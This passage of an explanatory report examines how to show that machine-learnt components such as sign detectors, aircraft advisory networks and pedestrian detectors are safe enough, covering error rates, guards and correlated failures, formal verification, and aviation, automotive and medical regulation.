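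To do this, developers need to know how often each disturbance occurs and how the model performs under real disturbances. They often test with artificial ones instead, because software can add noise or blur to any image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) studied 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial disturbances often brought little or no robustness to natural changes in the data. A network that tolerates computer-generated noise may therefore still fail when the lens is wet.

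Mathematical proofs of robustness don't supply the missing number either. Galibert and colleagues found that such proofs are mostly local. They show that a model's answer stays stable under small changes to one particular input. Engineers would still have to work out how much of the model's actual use falls within the regions the proofs cover.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can create an input that a model gets wrong, for instance by putting a sticker designed to fool it on a sign. Some changes are too small for people to notice. The basic calculation weights each wrong answer by how often its input occurs. That weighting is unreliable under attack, because an attacker can search for a failing image that no camera would record by chance and put it in front of the camera.

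To include attacks in Pai's sum, engineers would have to estimate how often they happen. If an attack makes the network miss a sign in all 12 images, the braking system would stay within its objective only if attackers altered fewer than about 1 sign in 6,700. Past records provide little evidence about this rate, because there may be no attacks for years until someone publishes a pattern that fools the network. That pattern could then work against every aircraft, since they all carry the same network.

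A worst-case measure can be used without knowing how often attacks occur. Testers specify what an attacker may do, such as adding a sticker up to a certain size, and count an image as a failure if any permitted change makes the network miss the sign. If the network met its limit on this stricter count, it would meet it however often attacks occurred. The result would cover only the changes that the testers had specified, and a network that meets an ordinary limit may be far from meeting the worst-case one.

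Pai's proposal therefore works for raindrops but not for attacks, at least while the error is an average over naturally occurring inputs. Pai's case study assumes that the pre-processing adds no adversarial changes to the images, and leaves relaxing that assumption to future work. Shift detectors may not help much either. Dario and colleagues class attacks among errors within the training distribution, since an altered image can have normal brightness, colour and detail.

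## Can safety be shown without relying on the model's error rate?

An error rate measured in tests can support only modest safety claims, and a change in conditions can undermine even those. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers should concentrate on using learnt models safely and stop trying to make the models themselves safe. They propose treating a learnt component as an untrusted black box and surrounding it with guards, which are separate mechanisms that check the component's output or situation while the system runs and can override it.

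### A safety argument that does not trust the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective, and it comes from conventional safety engineering. The strongest claims require near-complete knowledge, which nobody has of a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby want those claims to rest on simpler parts. Engineers already use a similar approach for bought-in software of unknown quality.

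Bloomfield and Rushby call the opposing view the trustworthiness perspective. It holds that careful training, testing and analysis can justify confidence in the model itself. Examples include Pai's derivation of an error limit and the region-by-region estimate described earlier, which Dong and colleagues published in its final form in 2023. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that Dong and colleagues' work meets many of their demands, but they object that much of its evidence is statistical and would want run-time checks as well. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, because safety arguments can rely on the model's own quality to varying degrees.

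Guarding a learnt component works best when the guard itself needs no machine learning. Suppose a learnt controller flies an unmanned aircraft that endangers nobody while it stays inside a block of empty airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect that the aircraft is nearing the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can then turn it back. The controller could make a mistake on every flight without weakening the safety argument. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise other road users.

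### What a guard adds to the calculation

Suppose a model and a guard both look for obstacles. The model misses 1 in 1,000 and the guard misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. But some conditions, such as low sun, may defeat both at once:

```
probability that both miss = m × ( s + (1 − s) × g )

m = probability that the model misses the obstacle
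s = share of the model's misses whose cause also defeats the guard
g = probability that the guard misses an obstacle for other reasons
```

If a tenth of the model's misses also defeat the guard, the result is 10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 11 times the figure for independent misses. The table also gives the result for a guard that is a hundred times better.

| Share of the model's misses that defeat the guard | Both miss, if g = 10⁻² | Both miss, if g = 10⁻⁴ |
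|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Once the guard shares a tenth of the model's misses, improving the guard makes almost no difference, because the combined miss rate can't fall below m × s, where m is the model's miss rate and s is the fraction of its misses that the guard shares. Engineers therefore have to make the model miss less often or find a guard that fails for different reasons.

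Testing the model and the guard separately would not reveal that they miss some of the same obstacles. If the guard misses a tenth of the obstacles the model misses, its miss rate over all obstacles rises only from 1% to 1.01%. The correlation between the two sets of misses is about 0.03.

Engineers would like to assume that the model and the guard fail independently because it saves so much testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a method for testing redundant parts separately. With this method, the 10⁻⁵ claim would be supported with 95% confidence if the model detected all of about 3,700 obstacles and the guard detected all of about 370. Testing the pair directly would take about 300,000 obstacles. In one of the paper's driving examples, which has a much stricter target, using two independent subsystems reduces the test data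 needed by a factor of about 28,700. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying failure probabilities in this way because, as Butler and Finelli argued for conventional programs, engineers cannot feasibly confirm the independence.

### Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Researchers asked this question about conventional software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system compares the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and an ambiguous specification can mislead all of them.

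Two models can fail on the same inputs even if their developers share nothing, because some inputs are hard for both models. Suppose 2% of images are hard, and each of two detectors misses the obstacle in half of those images and in no others. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1%. Even if their misses are independent within the hard images, both detectors miss the obstacle in a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all images. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.01%, which is 50 times too low.

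Gottschalk and colleagues trained small image classifiers with different training data, network designs and random starting values, but the errors of even the most different classifiers had a correlation of nearly 0.6. If two classifiers are each wrong on 1% of inputs, this correlation means that both are wrong on about 0.6% of inputs. The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional object worked better, but not well enough to treat their errors as independent.

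These were academic tasks such as recognising handwritten characters, so the figure of 0.6 does not apply to a camera and a radar on a car. But the guard in the earlier example lost most of its benefit at a correlation of only 0.03.

Studies of language models have also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, at least about twice the baseline. More accurate models had more similar errors. If detectors follow this pattern, shared failures will make up a growing proportion of the remaining errors as the detectors improve. The strength of the correlation varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3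 for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared which calculation problems each model answered correctly and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between models.

Combining object detectors also requires a rule for handling disagreement. The system can accept an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. The first rule misses the fewest objects but passes on every detector's false alarms. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures that do not depend on the rule:

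```
share that every detector gets right  ≤  reliability of the combination
                                      ≤  share that at least one gets right
```

The upper limit holds because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. Developers can use the gap between the limits to choose which detectors to combine before deciding how the detectors should vote. Nagao and Machida tested the idea on images from a driving simulator.

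Different models are still worth combining. In the earlier example, a guard that shares a tenth of the model's failures reduces missed obstacles by a factor of nine, though engineers can't claim the factor of 100 that independence would give.

### When the guard needs a learnt model too

Checking a driverless car's actions is easier than checking its perception. The perception software builds a picture of the surroundings, including the position of each road user, and the planning software uses that picture to choose a manoeuvre. A conventional program can calculate whether the manoeuvre leaves enough room to stop. But it uses the same picture, so if the perception software has missed a pedestrian, the program will approve a route straight through them.

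The guard therefore needs its own information about the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest automatic emergency braking based on a simple sensor such as radar. Engineers can assure such a system by conventional methods for a limited task, such as avoiding forward collisions on a motorway below a set speed. But it may brake hard when slowing slightly would have been enough, and so cause a rear-end collision.

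A guard also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. They also mention a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. The learnt software must still avoid the kinds of collision that the guard doesn't prevent.

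A guard that recognises cyclists, reads traffic lights or predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road will usually need a learnt model. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception without AI is difficult. Showing safety then depends on the error rate of the guard's model. To put the guard into a fault tree, engineers need to know how often its model misses an object, and in particular how often it misses objects that the main model has also missed. An ordinary test of the guard does not measure this second rate.

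In earlier work on guards, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) also included the model's performance in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems. The templates have separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour, along with one argument about the learnt sensor's performance and another about the sensor and its monitor together.

Adding sensors can create new failures in how their data are combined. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe, its software switched between the sensors' conflicting classifications, which included vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never established her path.

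### Layers, narrow conditions and different sensors

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the perception problem with defence in depth, or several layers of protection. Nuclear power stations, for example, have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

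In a driverless car, the middle layer could be a second learnt system with its own sensors and a simpler task, such as keeping a safe distance from everything on the road without identifying it. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer could move the car into another lane well before that.

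Errors in the main system determine how often the emergency brake has to act. If a car meets ten situations an hour in which an error would be dangerous, and errs in 1 in 1,000 of them, the brake has to act about once every 100 hours. A middle layer that catches nine in ten of these errors reduces this to once every 1,000 hours. The safety argument still depends on the emergency brake, so the middle layer needs only modest assurance. But today's simple brakes don't work for every danger that reaches them, as this argument requires.

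Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several specialised guards, each for a narrow set of conditions they call a micro-ODD (from "operational design domain"). Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead on a motorway and reduce speed gently. The selector that switches between guards would also need assurance. They think recognising the conditions is simple enough to assure, possibly even with a learnt model. If the selector is learnt, the calculation must include its error rate too.

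Engineers might find a guard for the airport braking system that needs no camera. An aircraft with a satellite position and a map of the airport could warn the pilot before entering a closed area, and low sun would not affect it. The system's limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed alerts per sign. If the map-based guard missed 1% of signs independently of the camera, the camera component would be allowed to miss 2%, and testers could check this with about 150 approaches instead of 15,000. But temporary signs put up during construction may be missing from the map and also look unusual to the network. If signs like these accounted for a tenth of the camera component's misses, the component would be allowed to miss only about 0.18% of signs, and testers would need about 1,600 approaches.

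### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification is another way to avoid relying on an error rate. A program tries to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given region, rather than testing examples. If the property is false, the program may find a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It looked up the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers explored replacing with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses one of five pieces of advice.

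*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these prototype networks. Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a program fixes which case applies to every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations and is easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by fixing a unit only when necessary, and often had to fix only about a tenth of the units. The table shows some of the results.

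| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Gives "clear of conflict" a good enough score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no result in time for 4 |
| Advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
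| Never advises a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No result in time |
| Advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining the network. The proofs cover every input in each region, which the earlier 1.5 million simulated encounters could not. They do not establish that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that the proofs were therefore not fully guaranteed.

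Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Most of the best ones calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a whole region, and divide the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. An annual competition compares the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, some of which originally took days to check.

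The networks in the 2026 problems range in size from about 100 adjustable numbers to 138 million. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000, and the largest network is an image classifier. Some of the classifier's problems change only a single pixel, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and the vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, have only two or three layers.

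The tools can also be wrong. The winner settled 3,164 problems in the main track and gave one incorrect or unsupported result, while an early version of another tool gave 955 such results. A safety argument that uses a proof therefore also needs evidence about the tool's reliability. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why a proof of robustness is not a proof of correctness

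Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which Katz and colleagues define as follows:

```
The network is robust at x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same
answer to x and to every x' whose inputs each differ from those of x
by at most δ.
```

Under the definition, a proof of robustness shows that the network gives the same answer for image x and every nearby image, whether or not that answer is right. If the network misses a sign in x, it also misses the sign in every nearby image. If it detects the sign, it is also correct on the nearby images, provided they all still show a sign. The competition's vision transformer problems allow each colour value to change by 1 part in 255. Two photographs taken a moment apart usually differ by more than that, so the proof would usually not cover the next image from the camera.

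Such a proof reveals little about how a network will perform in new conditions, as a set of traffic-sign networks in the competition shows. The developers trained them on German signs, and one classified 96% of German test images correctly. On sign types shared with other countries, it classified 88% of Belgian images and 82% of Chinese images correctly. Proofs of robustness around the German images would remain valid but would not reveal these drops in accuracy.

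Developers can combine proofs with testing by measuring certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is right and provably robust. Ladner and colleagues tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It was right on 83.5% of 10,000 test images, but its certified accuracy was only 66.0% for changes of up to 2 parts in 255 to the pixel values. The verification tool produced no result within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. A network with the same design was right on 57.2% of images and had a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8 parts in 255.

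The proof makes certified accuracy a stricter test than ordinary accuracy, but both are averages over a sample. To estimate how certified accuracy generalises to new images, developers need the same assumptions about representative data and the same sample-size calculations as for ordinary accuracy.

A proof can establish correctness on new inputs only if engineers can state the correct output for each one. For ACAS Xu, they had the lookup table. In one competition problem involving images, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, which serves as the correct output, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. A tool can check that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance throughout a small range of the generator's inputs. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from that range, but engineers still need evidence that real cameras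 produce similar pictures.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that formal methods are unlikely to scale to modern networks with millions or billions of units. It recommends statistical guarantees instead, which still rely on error rates.

### Which argument suits which function

Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case when the safety target is very strict and a conventional guard can enforce it. The table compares four functions.

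| Function | Strongest available argument | Safety target it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an unmanned aircraft inside empty airspace | A conventional guard | Up to the strictest, if the guard meets it |
| Replacing a lookup table with a small network | Proofs or an exhaustive comparison with the table | Strict, if the table and the tools are sound |
| Alerting a pilot to a "No Entry" sign | The component's measured failure rate | About 10⁻³ per flight hour |
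| Detecting people for a driverless car | Error rates, varied sensors, layers and road experience together | Not yet 10⁻⁷ per hour by argument alone |

For the pilot's alert, measuring the failure rate is the better approach because the target is modest enough to test directly and the pilot remains responsible for seeing the sign. Requiring near-complete understanding of the network would rule out a useful backup without making anyone safer. An additional guard could still reduce testing or support a stricter target if engineers can limit the failures it shares with the network.

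The driverless car is the hardest case for both positions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a target of about 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or stricter if the public expects much better than human driving. A conventional emergency brake covers too few kinds of accident to reach that target alone, and testing can't show that the cars meet it before they enter service. A developer can argue that the car is safe from its several layers of protection and the measured error rates of the models in them, but the result depends on how often those layers fail together. Restricting the car to slower roads or a separate track reduces what the developer has to prove.

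## What do regulators, standards and safety-case methods require?

Most regulators and standards bodies expect the developer of a learnt component to set a numerical performance target, but few specify the number. They differ on whether the developer must derive the target from a safety objective for the whole system, and on what evidence they accept. Aviation's documents on machine learning cover these points in the most detail, but they are still guidance and drafts.

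### EASA's guidance for aviation

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives and suggests how to meet them. EASA expects to develop these objectives into rules. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in the formal documents for a particular certification project.

The procedure in the Concept Paper closely resembles the one Pai published a year later. Applicants choose performance metrics that give a probability for each relevant way the component can fail. If the safety assessment is quantitative, these probabilities should be conservative estimates. Applicants must also provide a generalisation bound. They add its margin to the measured error, work out how post-processing changes the total, and check the resulting figure against the safety objective.

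For the airport sign detector, with the tolerance from Pai's test as the margin, the calculation would be:

```
miss rate measured on test images               0.100
margin for generalisation                     + 0.012
miss probability to assume                      0.112

chance of no alert (6 detections needed in 12)  1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign
limit from the safety objective                 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign
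```

EASA expects post-processing to improve performance in most cases. Here the component meets its limit with a factor of about two to spare, but only if misses on successive images are independent. A correlation between misses of less than 0.01 would be enough to use up that margin.

EASA recognises some of these difficulties. It warns that the error rates are averages and suggests that applicants look for parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated. It accepts that theoretical bounds for large networks are usually too loose, so applicants can obtain a bound from a large separate test set instead. EASA also concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

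The paper asks for several other kinds of evidence:

- **Data.** Applicants check that the data are complete and representative. One suggested method divides the domain into boxes, for example by altitude and time of day, and counts the examples in each. The test set must share no examples with the training or validation data, and should ideally come from real operation.
- **Robustness.** Applicants test the model with sensor noise, difficult conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to fool it.
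- **Redundancy.** If the design relies on two components failing independently, applicants should check, for example, that their errors are uncorrelated.
- **Monitoring.** Applicants decide before entry into service which data to record and what results would call the original assumptions into question. EASA suggests repeating the safety analysis with data from service.

EASA will initially accept learnt components in aircraft only if no part of them is at development assurance level A or B. It cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for some of the objectives at the highest levels. The limit also excludes the failure conditions whose targets are too strict for any practical amount of testing to confirm. The airport alert is well within the limit because its failure is minor.

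Generalisation also affects how critical a machine-learnt component is allowed to be. EASA restricts models trained without labels to level D, partly because applicants may find it harder to provide generalisation bounds for them. EASA does not yet accept models that continue to learn in service.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and describes them as a response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. That part of the Act requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it lets developers choose the values.

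EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them in service, and ensure that their training, validation and test data accurately represent operating conditions. The rules would at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and would allow learning only offline, with each update going through a controlled change process.

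In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds that the evidence should be clearly linked to the aviation safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified that a model performs well enough, generalises and is robust. To answer, applicants need a performance target related to safety, but the questions do not specify how precisely that target must be derived.

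The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict rule based on this view could exclude the airport sign detector no matter how rarely it missed a sign. EASA asks for explanations suited to the user and the situation, which is a weaker demand.

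The proposed rules were not final in autumn 2026. The public comment period closed in March, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that a person supervises remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* lists the document only as a proposed issue.

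According to the blog summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new issue would let some systems drop one assurance level if they are shown to make operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This could help a system like the airport alert, which adds protection for a pilot who is already responsible for seeing the signs. A lower assurance level mainly reduces how rigorous development must be, so applicants would still need to show how often the system fails.

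### The aviation standard that is still a draft

Industry committees are writing a standard for learnt components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would fill a gap between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for individual software items, such as DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the draft as of August 2025. The first edition would cover models up to assurance level C that developers train on labelled data and then leave unchanged.

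The presentation calls this a performance-based approach and describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers would set system-level requirements to guide the model's performance, data quality and development process. The severity of a failure would determine which objectives developers must meet.

The same presentation states that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with accepting errors unless "correct" means the model meets its performance requirement. A sign detector with a permitted miss probability of 0.1 would then be correct even though it misses some signs. The presentation treats the hardware that runs the model as subject to random failure, as in conventional practice. It does not include the model's own errors in the fault tree;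 Pai adds them.

The draft standard and EASA's guidance agree on level C for aircraft but differ for air traffic control. The draft allows learnt components at software assurance level 2 on one of the scales used there, whereas EASA's Issue 02 excludes levels 1 and 2. A component could therefore meet the draft standard but exceed EASA's limit.

The committees originally aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments, but had not done so by late October. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft that month, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases were due in June 2027, so the first users may have the standard for six months before they have official examples. The first edition also leaves out information security, so it offers little help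 with attackers who alter signs to fool a network.

### Cars

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian. Developers first set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for example that the car should cause no more injuries than careful human drivers. They then derive validation targets, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of failure. The standard prescribes this process but not the acceptable level of risk. Developers must test known dangerous situations and look for ones that nobody has yet identified. They can use analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving as evidence.

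ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the surrounding system, then argue that the component meets them, using evidence about data, tests, design and monitoring during use. The document sets no error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Neither document is law, but a regulator or customer can require a manufacturer to follow either one.

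The binding rules mostly set requirements for the whole vehicle. UN Regulation 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires the system not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To illustrate what is preventable when another car cuts in, it describes a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Approval authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must work out for itself how often the perception network may miss a car that cuts in.

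The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the whole system, the same figure that Bloomfield and Rushby propose. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. Testing before release could not confirm such a low rate, so approval has to depend on the rest of the safety argument.

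The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving. The draft rules rely on an audited safety case, tests and reporting from vehicles in service.

### Industrial equipment and medical devices

For industrial equipment, the main document on AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 that contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies by how far developers can apply existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508, to them: in full, only with additional methods, or not at all. It describes properties that developers should consider and ways to check them, but gives no acceptable error rate. ISO and IEC have since begun a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this work into requirements.

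Medical regulators ask for measured performance, but they usually judge it by weighing benefits against risks. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A device that misses some cases may still be worth approving if many patients would otherwise not be examined.

One example is IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018 after a trial in primary care clinics. The trial's preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system correctly clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

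These thresholds did not come from a fault tree. The trial also shows that whether a system passes can depend on how the regulator treats uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the 85% threshold. If the regulator had required the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold, passing would have taken a better system, a lower threshold or a larger trial.

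EU law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after release and, in most cases, to keep collecting clinical evidence. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to an AI device. The plan describes, for example, how the manufacturer will retrain and retest the model and what results the new version must achieve. Retesting is necessary because old test results do not apply to a retrained model. Monitoring also has to include checks against later diagnoses, because a hospital may not otherwise discover which patients the model missed.

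### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Several of these regimes call for a safety argument without explaining how to construct one for a learnt model. The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a six-stage method for doing so. Paterson and colleagues describe the stages and supply an argument template for each. Developers fill in the templates with their own claims and evidence, and the completed templates form the component's safety case.

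The stages define the component's role, set requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the system. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a car that must stop at stop signs. The requirements become more specific at each step:

| Level | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | An acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
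| Component | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a false sign in under 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model robustness | The same score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |

To turn a vehicle-level requirement into a component-level one, developers estimate how many stop signs the car will meet per 1,000 miles, how many frames the camera takes of each, and how many detections the software needs. They can base the acceptable number of missed signs on the performance of a careful and competent driver. Pai uses the same approach to turn a requirement per flight hour into one per image. However, Paterson and colleagues do not work through the arithmetic behind the 95%. Under AMLAS, developers must find the number themselves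 and justify it.

Average precision combines recall with precision, the share of reported signs that are real. To calculate it, testers vary the confidence threshold for reporting a sign, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Mean average precision averages this area over the types of object, of which there is only one here.

Suppose a model finds 90% of the signs with no false reports, and never finds the other 10%. The area under its curve is 0.90, so it meets the model requirement. But it misses signs in 10% of frames, twice the 5% that the component requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three component requirements, which would expose this mismatch. Developers could avoid the mismatch by setting separate limits for missed signs, false reports and position errors.

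AMLAS also turns the robustness requirement into a requirement for data. Its example divides rain, fog and glare into four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage into three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data must include every combination that can occur. This is much easier than estimating performance separately for each one. To show with 95% confidence that the model finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, testers need 59 independent images without a miss. Doing this for all 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 images.

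Developers must check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, they use images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so they have to remove signs that are not used on British roads. They also find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The safety case records these decisions so that a reviewer can challenge them, for instance by asking whether synthetic rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

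Under AMLAS, the development team does not see the final verification data. Paterson and colleagues want these data to contain disproportionately many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. As with the extra fog images discussed earlier, developers must weight the results by how often each condition occurs before using them in a fault tree.

Developers can add formal verification. In an illustrative result for artificial fog, the model's score stays above 0.90 until the fog reaches 0.5 on the tool's scale. If normal operation never brings thicker fog than that, the developers can argue that the model is robust, but they first have to establish what 0.5 means on a real road.

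### Which requirements are binding?

The rules that currently bind manufacturers mostly apply to whole vehicles or medical devices. Provisions for linking a model's performance to a system safety objective appear only in guidance, drafts or voluntary standards. A developer can therefore follow an approved process with a performance target that is too lenient, unless a reviewer checks how the target was derived.

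| Regime | Status | Numerical target | Link to a system safety objective | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Applicant sets it | Yes, where the safety assessment is quantitative | Test results with a margin, data checks, monitoring |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Organisation defines indicators | Linked to the safety assessment, exact method unsettled | Representative and independent data, tests, monitoring |
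| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Performance thresholds | Requirements come from the system level | Development objectives that depend on severity |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Developer sets it | Yes, through an acceptance criterion | Analysis, simulation, track and road tests |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Developer sets it | Yes, through safety requirements | Argument about data, tests, design and monitoring |
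| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | For the vehicle's behaviour | None prescribed for the model | Audit, track and road tests |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Binding | Indicative, for the whole system | None prescribed for the model | Audit, tests, reports from service |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | None | None required | Suggested properties and checks |
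| Medical device rules | Binding law with guidance | Usually set for each device | Usually a balance of benefit and risk | Performance studies, monitoring after release |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Developer sets and justifies it | Yes | Safety case with data and verification results |
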